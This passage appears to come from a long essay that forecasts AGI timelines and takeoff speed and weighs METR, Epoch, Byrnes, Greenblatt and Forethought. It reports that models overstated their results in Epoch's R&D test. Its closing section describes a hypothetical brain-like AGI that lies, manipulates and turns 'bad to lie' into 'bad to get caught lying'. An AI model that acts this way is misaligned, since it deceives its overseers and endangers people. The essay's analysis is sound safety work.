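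The main number is also uncertain. If Anthropic's true acceleration was 1.3-fold, at the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be only about $1.3^{0.8} \approx 1.23$. At the high end, it would be about 2.4. The low-end result would have surprised few people, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

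In METR's firmest measurement, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the most important part of the argument.

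The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both could be right, since money also buys staff and experiments. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

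A controlled experiment gives some support for large gains on individual tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, working with one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

That result doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company, because research also needs chips for experiments. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output when the number of chips stays the same. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would then have to raise their output by a factor of $1.7^2 \approx 2.9$.

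In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the new evidence points to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He notes that small changes in an accelerating trend make a large difference to the date. The project's own record supports this, since Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of one report.

### How the need for a new design would show up

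If LLMs lack something that AGI needs, the natural way to represent this in an effective-compute model is to change the amount of effective compute that AGI requires. A forecaster could set this requirement so high in some simulated futures that LLMs never meet it, which would lower the chance of AGI by any given date. The size of the drop would depend entirely on the share of futures treated this way, and the trend in effective compute is no evidence of what that share should be.

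A new design could also bring the date forward. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so finding an algorithm 1,000 times as efficient would add three years' growth at once. A forecasting model that assumes smooth progress leaves out such a jump unless its builders add one.

The evidence behind the November update mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so it does little to show whether LLMs lack anything. Byrnes already allows for unlimited improvement at some things, so he could accept METR's whole estimate without changing his view.

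Tasks that need judgement are a better test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. That improvement is some evidence against a fixed limit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so this evidence will probably build up slowly.

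### How long until a new design?

In May 2026 Scott Alexander tried to put a date on a new design. In Astral Codex Ten, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb in which the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. If $T$ years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will be longer than $t$ exactly when that share is less than $T/(T+t)$, which has probability $T/(T+t)$.

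The transformer was nine years old, so $T = 9$. The chance of a breakthrough is $3/12$, or 25%, within three years; $5/14$, or about 36%, within five years (by mid-2031); and $9/18$, or 50%, within nine years. Alexander concludes that the need for a new design is no reason to forecast AGI only in the distant future, because it could still arrive about as soon as believers in LLMs expect.

His conclusion is more reliable than his numbers, which depend heavily on which breakthrough he counts from, as the dates in his own family tree of AI show.

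| Last comparable breakthrough | Years since | Chance of another within 5 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 71% | 2028 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 56% | 2030 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 2042 |
| Networks of several layers (1967) | 59 | 8% | 2085 |

Alexander thinks AGI will probably use deep learning, so he considers only the transformer and deep learning as its last shared ancestor with LLMs. This fits LeCun's design but not Byrnes's. The last ancestor Byrnes's design shares with LLMs is probably much older, so under Alexander's rule the wait for it would be far longer.

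Lindy's law also fits badly with his argument that growing numbers of researchers make up for ideas getting harder to find, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. If breakthroughs arrive at random with a constant average rate, the time since the last one has no effect on how long the next will take. With an average gap of nine years, the chance of a breakthrough is 28% within three years and 43% within five, a little higher than under Lindy's law. The chance of waiting more than 45 years is less than 1%, compared with 17% under Lindy's law.

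AGI may also need more than one breakthrough. If it needs two as big as the transformer, the constant rate gives only an 11% chance that both will arrive within five years. On the other hand, someone may already have made the next discovery, and it could have been in an obscure paper for years. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and few people could have known then that it would be the basis of chatbots.

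Alexander expects a new design to continue the old trend from where LLMs stop. He points out that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT mainly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the data centres. This is a good reason to expect a short delay after the new design is discovered, but a weaker reason to expect the same trend, because people remember the designs that worked, and those look like a continuous line in hindsight.

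He also thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing alternatives while scaling still brings gains, which would leave most of the search to smaller groups until LLMs stall. LLMs might stall at different tasks at different times, and could still be improving at mathematics long after they had stopped improving at running a business. A new design could start out far worse than LLMs at mathematics but better at running a business, so it wouldn't fit at a single point on the old curve.

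Byrnes gives a wide range without a formula. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he writes that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away and adds "who knows really". That puts it between mid-2030 and mid-2050. Suppose "probably" means 80%, spread evenly over those 20 years, with 10% before and 10% after. The chance of AGI by mid-2031 is then

$$10\% + 80\% \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 14\%$$

This is less than half of Alexander's figure, though it assumes an even spread, which is only one way to read a rough guess. Byrnes's date is for AGI itself and Alexander's is for the breakthrough, but this matters little if Byrnes is right that getting from the breakthrough to AGI would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

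### Combining the forecasts

Someone who isn't sure whether LLMs will be enough has to combine these numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that they will. For illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance of AGI by mid-2031 if LLMs are enough, and a 36% chance if they aren't:

$$P(\text{AGI by 2031}) = 0.80\,p + 0.36\,(1-p)$$

| Belief that LLMs are enough | AGI by 2031, with 36% for a new design | AGI by 2031, with 14% for a new design |
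|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 58% | 47% |
| 90% | 76% | 73% |

With Alexander's 36%, even a strong sceptic about LLMs should take AGI by 2031 seriously. Using the 14% from Byrnes's range instead halves the sceptic's total but hardly changes the believer's. People who doubt LLMs would therefore benefit most from a better estimate of how long a new design will take, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

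Time will change $p$ as well. Suppose someone starts at 50% and thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if LLMs are enough, but only 20% if they aren't. If 2029 begins without AGI, their belief that LLMs are enough should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The AI Futures Project's early dates are useful partly because they let readers test the scaling view within about two years, whereas readers might not be able to rule out Byrnes's range until 2050.

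Surveys of researchers give a low starting value for $p$. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people as part of a report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Byrnes's impression that doubt about LLMs is mainstream outside AI safety.

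However, the question was about scaling up the methods of the time, while most people with the scaling view also expect those methods to be steadily refined. Someone could doubt that bigger versions of 2024's models would become AGI and still expect LLMs with better memory and more RL to become AGI. The respondents were also mostly academics, and they answered long before the results of 2026. A new survey with separate questions about refined LLMs and AI with a different basic design would be much more useful here.

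The best-known survey of dates is also old. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that almost 3,000 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023, gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human work better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The question didn't specify which design would succeed. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, got 2047 when they asked about every task, but 2116 when they asked about fully automating every occupation. A gap of almost 70 years between such similar questions suggests that few respondents had a worked-out forecast.

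### Will LLMs find the new design?

The sum above leaves out the possibility that LLMs discover the design that replaces them. If that raised the chance of a new design by 2031 from 36% to 60%, someone who gave LLMs only a 10% chance of being enough would raise their overall forecast for general AI by 2031 from 40% to 62%.

Byrnes expects LLMs to be only research tools in the search for the new design. He says he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after that design appears. But whether he is right matters a great deal for forecasting when AGI arrives. If progress depends on a few people having the right idea, it could take decades, while a data centre full of AI systems capable of doing the research might test thousands of ideas a week.

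Epoch AI ran perhaps the most direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

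This is a much smaller challenge than finding a new basic design. The models knew what kind of thing to look for, and people had already shown that a better method existed. Their failure is therefore evidence that LLMs in mid-2026 could not find a successor to the transformer. But this is only one task, and models have been improving quickly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that evaluations with easily checked answers have made full automation of research seem closer than it is. Two case studies are a small sample, but the results match METR's finding that models are weaker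 at judgement than at coding.

Earlier in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents improve the training of a small language model. The improvements were real but minor, such as adjusting constants in the procedure that updates the weights, and one was just a different random starting point. The forum post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* quotes his remark that the agents felt "cagey" about open-ended ideas. The post also cites Terence Tao's view that AI was mainly good at solving the easiest of many open mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November has made that view outdated, and AI could similarly move beyond minor improvements in AI research.

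A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, partly because it may perform poorly in a small test and well in a large one. This difficulty would matter less if Byrnes is right that his algorithm needs little computing power.

The companies differ on how much they say AI is helping. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and investment.

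Seven weeks later, in an interview covered by The News International, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October account deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but it may already have been going out of date. At Anthropic, too, METR heard that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, with only some signs that fully independent contributions from AI would soon matter more. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, is confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but he writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that there is little evidence of paradigm-shifting insights from it.

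### Can AI researchers manage without human data?

In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how LLMs might get past this point. It accepts that today's algorithms need far too much data to learn every job in the economy, but it expects AIs doing research inside a data centre to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. That algorithm could then learn ordinary jobs from a few months of messy real-world data.

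This is surprisingly close to what Byrnes expects. The essay uses one of his arguments, that the human learning algorithm evolved for life on the savannah but also works for string theory. The disagreement is mainly about whether LLMs can make the discovery.

Forethought calls one objection to its own view the "paradigm tax". LLMs understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs involving it. When an AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough for a system that needs many examples to learn. An AI could therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a large body of training material about each new technique, but this would take time and computing power.

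According to the essay, the tax would slow progress, but progress would still accelerate. Suppose the first major advance takes 12 months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so the next two take 8 and 5.3 months. If the tax makes every advance take 50% longer, the first three take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each advance is still faster than the last.

That conclusion depends on the tax staying the same. The tax might grow if each advance took AI further from anything people had written. If it multiplied the time by another 1.5 at every step, it would exactly cancel the speed-up, and every advance after the first would take as long as the one before. Forethought expects better learning methods to overcome the tax eventually. Byrnes's argument about linear algebra implies a more pessimistic answer, because he doubts that LLMs can build on new concepts just by reading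 explanations of them, no matter how many explanations the LLMs write.

According to the essay, a shortage of computing power could also stop progress from accelerating. Some improvements to algorithms show their value only in larger training runs, and a fixed supply of chips would rule out those runs. This is a bigger problem for LLMs than for an algorithm that could run on a gaming graphics card.

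The main limit of Forethought's argument for predicting when AGI will arrive is that its "explosion" starts when a company could already make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought says much less about how LLMs will get that far, and it accepts that a shortage of data could plausibly delay them. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. They may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for each part of the job, and how long that takes will affect when AGI arrives, whichever design comes first.

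## How fast progress would be once a brain-like approach works

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look like a minor research topic for years and then to reach superintelligence within about two years of first looking important. He guesses this last stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The upper figure is two years of work for 15 people, or under four months for a laboratory of 100.

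### Why it would look useless for so long

LLMs became useful early because they can repeat what people have already worked out. A system that learns without imitation has to build its understanding from scratch. Byrnes illustrates the difference in *Foom & Doom 1* with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children invented when they had no grammatical language around them. An LLM trained on text without any grammar would never start writing grammatical sentences. But a program with the children's ability and little experience would be worth almost nothing to a company that could use an LLM instead.

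To attract attention, the new system would have to do something impressive that LLMs can't, such as help with AI research in a new way or open a large new market. Byrnes thinks it would need language and serious reasoning to do that, and he can't think of anything that would let a system get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. He compares the system to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled human player but needed very little further work to become far better than any human.

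The length of this step depends on what counts as impressive. As LLMs improve, a rival has to do more to impress anyone, so it would be closer to superintelligence by the time it did. But a new design might first overtake LLMs at something fairly modest. A robot that could tidy an unfamiliar house would be very valuable long before it could do science. Byrnes allows that early versions might make money in robotics, but he expects them to remain a niche that most people ignore. Robots that do housework would probably get more attention than that, because their market would be very large.

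### From human level to superintelligence

Once a brain-like system reached human level, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, usually responds to such lists by arguing that developers could do all these things before the system reached human level, to make up for its weaknesses, so the improvements would be spread out over time.

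Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the system do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He asks his critics to name such a bottleneck and says he can't think of one.

Byrnes expects a training run to take perhaps two weeks, even though people take about 20 years to grow up, because chips are fast and developers can run many streams of experience in parallel. He thinks researchers would have made training efficient while the system was still a toy, because nobody would start a year-long run if a few months of engineering could shorten it. At the low end of his range, a single run passes both thresholds within the same week.

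None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving the system}}$$

People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually assume that progress will be hard and get harder, but that AIs doing research will supply an enormous amount of effort. In AI 2027 (2025), the leading company runs 200,000 copies of its model at 30 times human speed, which would amount to 6 million person-years of work over a full year. It later runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which would amount to 15 million. Byrnes expects progress to be so easy that an ordinary team would be enough.

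*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which underlies that scenario, estimates how much work LLMs would need by giving the time each step would take if only humans did the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

| Step | Human researchers only | Forecast with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 4 months |
| To an AI vastly better than the best human researchers | 19 years | 4 months |
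| To superintelligence | 95 years | 5 months |

The human-only steps add up to 118 years of research by a whole company. This total is little more than a guess, because the last estimate has an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The forecasters replaced this model in December 2025.

On this path there should be plenty of warning, because AI has to speed up research before takeoff can begin. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026 was already five months ahead of the scenario. Takeoff on Byrnes's path could begin without this warning.

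### Weak versions on large clusters

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects somebody to build a weak, inefficient version of the new design well before an efficient one. That version would first become useful on a huge cluster of chips. He expects a much larger system of the same kind to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

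Progress in Go followed this order. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat a professional player in 2015 ran on 176 graphics chips. Two years later AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, played far better on one machine with four specialised chips.

Greenblatt also denies that a simple core would be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research. And the brain seems to him much more complicated than an LLM.

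Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. That event is much narrower than the one Byrnes predicts, which could take two years. Greenblatt expects takeoff to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, so the two ranges overlap. He and Byrnes disagree more about how much useful AI of the new kind would exist beforehand, and how many chips it would need.

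Greenblatt takes sudden jumps more seriously than the 3% suggests. He gave a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that one would happen by the time of extreme superintelligence. He thinks people in AI safety underrate this possibility.

### How much computing separates good from superhuman

AlphaZero is Byrnes's main analogy for the last stretch, so Greenblatt worked out what that stretch required in Go. He measures skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median player. On a bell curve, a player at 2 SD is better than about 98% of the others. Greenblatt puts the best human at about 4.5 SD and calls a program strongly superhuman at 7.5 SD, which is 5.5 SD above the player at 2 SD.

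From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computing added 2 to 4 SD. If it adds $s$, the increase needed to cross the gap is

$$10^{5.5/s}$$

This comes to 24-fold when $s = 4$ and 560-fold when $s = 2$. Greenblatt gives a range of roughly 30-fold to 300-fold. But he expects AI that matches top humans to gain only about 1.2 SD from each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the same gap requires $10^{4.58}$, or about 38,000, times as much computing.

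Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, the crossing takes 1.2 years with a slope of 4 SD and 3.9 years with a slope of 1.2 SD. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of slope, and there is little evidence for any particular one.

Greenblatt explains the lower figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, and he thinks it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On programming and mathematics contests, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD higher than the one before, with about ten times the compute at each step. He also assumes that developers use part of every tenfold increase to run more copies and run them faster, so a developer who cared only about ability might do better than 1.2. He describes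 the error bars as huge.

The figure for Go is shaky too, because it comes from hours 15 to 40 of a single run, and progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. In those hours, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best. It also searched ahead during play, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to 1 SD without that search.

For a brain-like system, however, a steeper slope may be right. The 1.2 SD estimate comes mostly from LLMs. When Greenblatt uses the correlation between people's brain size and IQ instead, he gets 2 to 6 SD for each tenfold increase in training compute. This correlation is a weak guide to what would happen if someone built a brain ten times larger, but it does come from data on brains. So a reader who accepts Byrnes's premise about the design also has some reason to accept his faster crossing.

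The amount of compute used to train the first working version matters as much as the slope. The table starts from two possible amounts for a system at 2 SD, Byrnes's guess for a brain-like AGI and $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Extra computing | Total, starting from $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP | Total, starting from $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
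| 4 SD | 24 times | $5\times10^{23}$ | $2\times10^{27}$ |
| 2 SD | 560 times | $10^{25}$ | $6\times10^{28}$ |
| 1.2 SD | 38,000 times | $8\times10^{26}$ | $4\times10^{30}$ |

If the first version is as small as Byrnes expects, even the shallowest slope requires only 40 times GPT-4's training compute. A company with data centres built for LLMs could probably supply most of that without waiting for new chips. If the first version already fills a large cluster, the same slope requires far more compute than any existing hardware can provide, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

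### Mixing the new design with LLMs and imitation

Greenblatt expects developers to combine an early version of the new design with LLMs, or to train it partly by imitation. The design might then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and continue the existing trend instead of breaking it. He suggests that a brain-like learner would do better with $10^{26}$ FLOP of imitation on the best available data, even though human brains get no such training.

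Byrnes doubts this. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she can notice and ask him what he means. Byrnes thinks a brain module that made her repeat Bob's words then would get in the way of her learning. He also sees little to gain from adding other parts of the brain's design to an LLM. AI developers already know about the brain's error signals and feedback loops, and he thinks the cortex's algorithm is the part that matters.

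Greenblatt replies that LLMs learn more from imitation than how to repeat what they've seen, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other tasks. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, supports his view. Imitating human players gave it a useful starting point, and it still improved further through RL.

AlphaGo's history partly supports each side. The first version imitated human games before it practised against itself, and it used a kind of search already found in older Go programs. This hybrid beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaGo Zero then dropped the human games and became stronger. Imitation turned out to be unnecessary, but it produced a champion more than a year earlier, which gave outsiders that much more warning of what was coming.

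AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, in 2017. Three years later, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its search, and this hybrid remained among the strongest chess programs in the world.

Byrnes drew an analogy from the same history, comparing LLMs to the older Go programs and the new design to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs already played fairly well, and that AlphaGo needed a great deal of hardware and a year or two to beat the best humans. He said the analogy therefore implies that LLMs would automate much of human work before the new design arrived, whereas Byrnes describes superintelligence appearing while life is still much as it is now.

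### Naming a bottleneck

Greenblatt does name a bottleneck. The first system to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would then have to remove that inefficiency bit by bit. If algorithms become $r$ times as efficient each year, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The usual historical estimate for LLM pretraining is threefold a year, which gives 6.3 years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, finds a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, counting the training that follows pretraining. At those rates, developers would need 2.5 or 1.7 years. But MIRI measured how quickly developers could match abilities that some model already had, and they can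 do part of this by training on a stronger model's output. Developers of the first brain-like AGI would have no stronger model of the same kind to copy.

Another commenter suggested a different bottleneck. Evolution improves brains through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build an expensive or rather dim AGI, and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the pieces wouldn't yet do anything LLMs can't. A third commenter supported him with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

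Either account could be right. Which one is depends largely on whether researchers copy the brain or invent their own substitutes for its parts, because inventors tend to keep whatever already works.

If researchers do get stuck, Byrnes expects neuroscience to help. He says there are about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works. Few of them are much use to an AI engineer today, but once people understood the main algorithm, they could quickly see which details mattered and copy them. Greenblatt thinks this could happen but probably won't, especially before AI can do the research itself. Neuroscientists with access to the same papers still have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex. Understanding the main algorithm would settle many of those disputes, though it might also show that researchers had recorded the wrong things.

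Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do. He referred to this argument in a note he added to his essay in July 2026. Many people instead take the history of LLMs as evidence that a new method leaves years of improvements to find. If researchers did need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements, a sudden takeoff would be much less plausible.

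His main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's group removed the main innovations one at a time in small training runs, those innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. The group estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 that small experiments can't explain.

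Much of the missing factor comes from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. This supports Byrnes's claim that researchers did not make a long series of large discoveries, but it weakens his claim that they would make a brain-like system efficient while it was still a toy. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose most important innovations work best at large scale. People working with toy models could easily miss or reject such improvements.

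Byrnes replies that brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on a huge collection of training text, so nobody would spend years improving one, and that it would need so little computing that researchers could test ideas at full size. This is a good answer if he is right about the computing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the pattern can support an argument for or against an explosion in AI software, depending on the rest of the model. Byrnes doesn't consider the LLM analogy strong evidence either way, and he says he hasn't checked the history of image recognition, which might give a different answer.

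### Work has no perfect simulator

AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, determine who won, and start again at no cost. One of Byrnes's readers objected that most work has none of these advantages, since failed experiments cost money and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right. The programmer geohot makes a broader version of this objection in *there is no hard takeoff* (2023), where he points out that the universe is enormously more complex than Go and contains all the other players too. He expects AI to replace most human thinking, but along a smooth exponential.

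The complexity of the world is a weaker objection than it first appears, because people have to cope with it too. A superintelligence only has to learn from messy experience faster than they do. Byrnes imagines it learning things as needed, rather than knowing everything at the start. An AI that had never heard of cryptocurrency might, when asked about it, spend a day reading and trying out code, which would be like months or years of study for a person, and come back knowing more than an expert.

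Reading and coding are unusually easy to speed up, though. Suppose a project takes a person a year of thinking and a year of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast still needs slightly more than a year. Such waits would limit what a superintelligence could do in medicine or manufacturing more than they would delay its arrival, because AI research takes place mostly on computers.

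The need for real-world experience could still slow the training of a brain-like system. Fitting a 20-year childhood into two weeks means running it about 500 times as fast, and no robot can handle objects or talk to people at that speed. Most of the experience would have to come from recordings, simulated worlds or many robots working in parallel. Recordings don't respond to what the learner does, and simulated people may not behave like real ones. This is probably the most concrete bottleneck anyone has raised with Byrnes, although a system that needed as little experience as a person might not need many robots to overcome it.

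### How long earlier changes of method took

Past changes of method in machine learning have mostly taken years.

| Change | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers replace LSTMs in leading language models | 2017–2018 | 1 |
| Developers correct the balance between model size and data | 2020–2022 | 2 |
| Go programs go from beating a professional to learning without human games | 2015–2017 | 2 |
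| Stockfish adopts a neural network after losing to AlphaZero | 2017–2020 | 3 |
| The first LLMs lead to GPT-4 | 2018–2023 | 5 |
| AlphaGo leads to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from two hours of play | 2015–2021 | 6 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland say the last of these took about a decade, but the first version of EfficientZero came out in 2021. They use this example to argue that a basic scientific obstacle to automating AI research would take years, not decades, to overcome.

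Byrnes thinks a new design could progress faster than LLMs did in the five years before GPT-4, because it could use the data centres and trained experts that companies already have. Greenblatt would say that even the fast cases gave people a year or more to watch an imperfect version improve. The list is also biased towards speed, because it includes only methods that succeeded. Deep learning was still a minor research area in 2012, decades after the first multi-layer networks.

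Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 over whether progress would be sudden or gradual. Christiano's gradual view predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Byrnes expects no such obvious growth before superintelligence. Greenblatt treats the enormous investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for the gradual view, since the sudden view gave no reason to expect it. By that estimate, someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the sudden view a one-in-three chance. But almost all the money has gone into LLMs, so it is weaker evidence about a brain-like design, which nobody has built.

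AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years. Its paper has 17 authors and came out two years after AlphaGo first beat a professional. If all 17 had worked on nothing else for those two years, it would have taken 34 person-years to get from a program that could beat a professional to one that taught itself to beat everybody. Within two more months, DeepMind had extended the method to chess and shogi. However, all three games have exact rules and a clear winner, and extending such a method to running a company would be a much larger step.

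## Which motives each kind of training produces

If Byrnes is right about takeoff, developers will have little time to correct a brain-like AGI that has the wrong motives. Unless someone invents a new alignment technique, he expects such a system to lie and manipulate whenever that helps it, and not to care whether people live or die. He is much less worried about today's LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls them basically fine and finds it implausible that their good behavior hides a plot. He thinks the difference comes from how each kind of system learns to act.

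### The man in the ice-cream queue

Byrnes thinks an LLM gets its skill mostly from imitating people, while a brain-like AGI would get it from plans that its rewards had made attractive. He expects each system's motives to come from the same source as its skill.

An LLM that imitates human behaviour picks up something like the desires and habits that underlie it. In most human writing, a person who is kind on one page doesn't turn out to have been planning a betrayal, so a model that has learned to continue such writing will usually stay kind if it starts out that way.

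An RL agent that watches people learns facts but doesn't adopt their motives. Suppose it sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that he wants ice cream, that he gets some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. If the agent already likes ice cream, it now knows how to get some. But nothing it saw makes it want to queue as an end in itself, or feel pleased for Ahmed. Understanding his feelings wouldn't change this, just as a hunter can work out what an animal wants and fears and still kill it.

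Most people react to Ahmed differently, feeling sorry for him if he looks sad and caring about fitting in with what others do. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which are part of the brain's reward function. He thinks people are so used to these drives that they mistake them for a natural result of intelligence. Someone who has met mostly sincere people, and LLMs that imitate them, will tend to trust a friendly brain-like AGI too, even though their reasons for trusting those people and LLMs don't apply to it.

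The example shows that watching kindness isn't enough to make an agent kind. But the contrast with LLMs is less sharp than it sounds. Byrnes notes that LLMs don't always generalize as a person would. Users can trick them into breaking their rules, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats.

### From indifference to ruthlessness

Indifference to people does not by itself make an AI dangerous, since a chess program is indifferent to people and harms nobody. To argue that indifference can be dangerous, Byrnes asks in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) how an AI could found a company and run it for years. Random actions would never work, so he thinks the AI must either imitate people who know how to do it or search for actions that lead to the future it prefers. Preferences about future results are called consequentialist preferences, and RL and planning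 programs are built to satisfy them by any available means.

This kind of search can turn a mild goal into an extreme one. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" can become a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying".

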